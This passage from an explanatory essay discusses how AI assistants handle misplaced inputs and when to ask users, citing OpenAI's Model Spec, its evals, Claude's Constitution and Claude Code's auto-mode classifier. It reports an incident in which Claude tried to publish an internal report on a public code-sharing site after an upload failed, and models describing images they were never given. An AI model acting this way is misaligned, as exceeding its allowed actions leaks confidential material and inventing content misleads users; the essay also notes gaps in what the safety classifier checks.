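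Ignoring the material is safest when it is irrelevant to the task, such as error messages above a request for a summary. The experiments with gibberish showed that the assistant still can't be sure the text hasn't affected its answer, but a note would give the user little to act on. If the user might have meant to ask about something in the messages, one sentence at the end is enough.

If a developer adds a line to the prompt to get all this, the new instruction can have side effects. In SEAM, an instruction to leave out stray remarks made Opus break some of the code it edited.

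### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives much the same rule in words. In the October 2025 version, the assistant has to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble a question would cause. Before asking, it should try to fill gaps from the context or from sources such as files and the web. If the question would be trivial, the assistant may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. It should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

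The examples make the balance clearer:

| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others |
| A Valentine's card for a husband, with no details | Ask about him first |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |
| Translate code and output nothing else | Translate it, with the assumed runtime in a code comment |
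| Delete old promotional emails | Offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them |

The code example is useful for misplaced inputs because it shows how to include a note within a strict format. The pill example resembles the missing-image tests, in which models often described pictures they hadn't been given.

OpenAI also directly addresses user mistakes. If a message contains contradictory information or the source of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could have bad consequences. Company B's name in a file attached to a question about company A could count as contradictory information, though the examples in that part of the document all involve malicious text. OpenAI also warns against asking people to confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to approving everything. Anthropic's test with the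 dangerous commands suggests this risk is real.

An update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant here because a request to summarise company A's quarter from company B's spreadsheet rests on a false premise.

A written norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of the prompts, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. But the test has only 596 prompts for 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, and it doesn't cover images or agents. It therefore can't show how reliably a model asks about a doubtful file, particularly in the middle of a long task, when asking is more disruptive and a mistake does more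 harm.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and Anthropic uses it in training. In Claude Code, Anthropic has also moved part of the decision about whether to proceed out of the model. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

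This places the interruptions just before actions that are hard to undo, which is where the decision rule would place many of its own. But the classifier assesses only what an action could do, without checking whether the material used belongs to the task. It might stop an agent from emailing a confidential spreadsheet to strangers, but it would have no basis for stopping one from saving company B's revenue in a report about company A.
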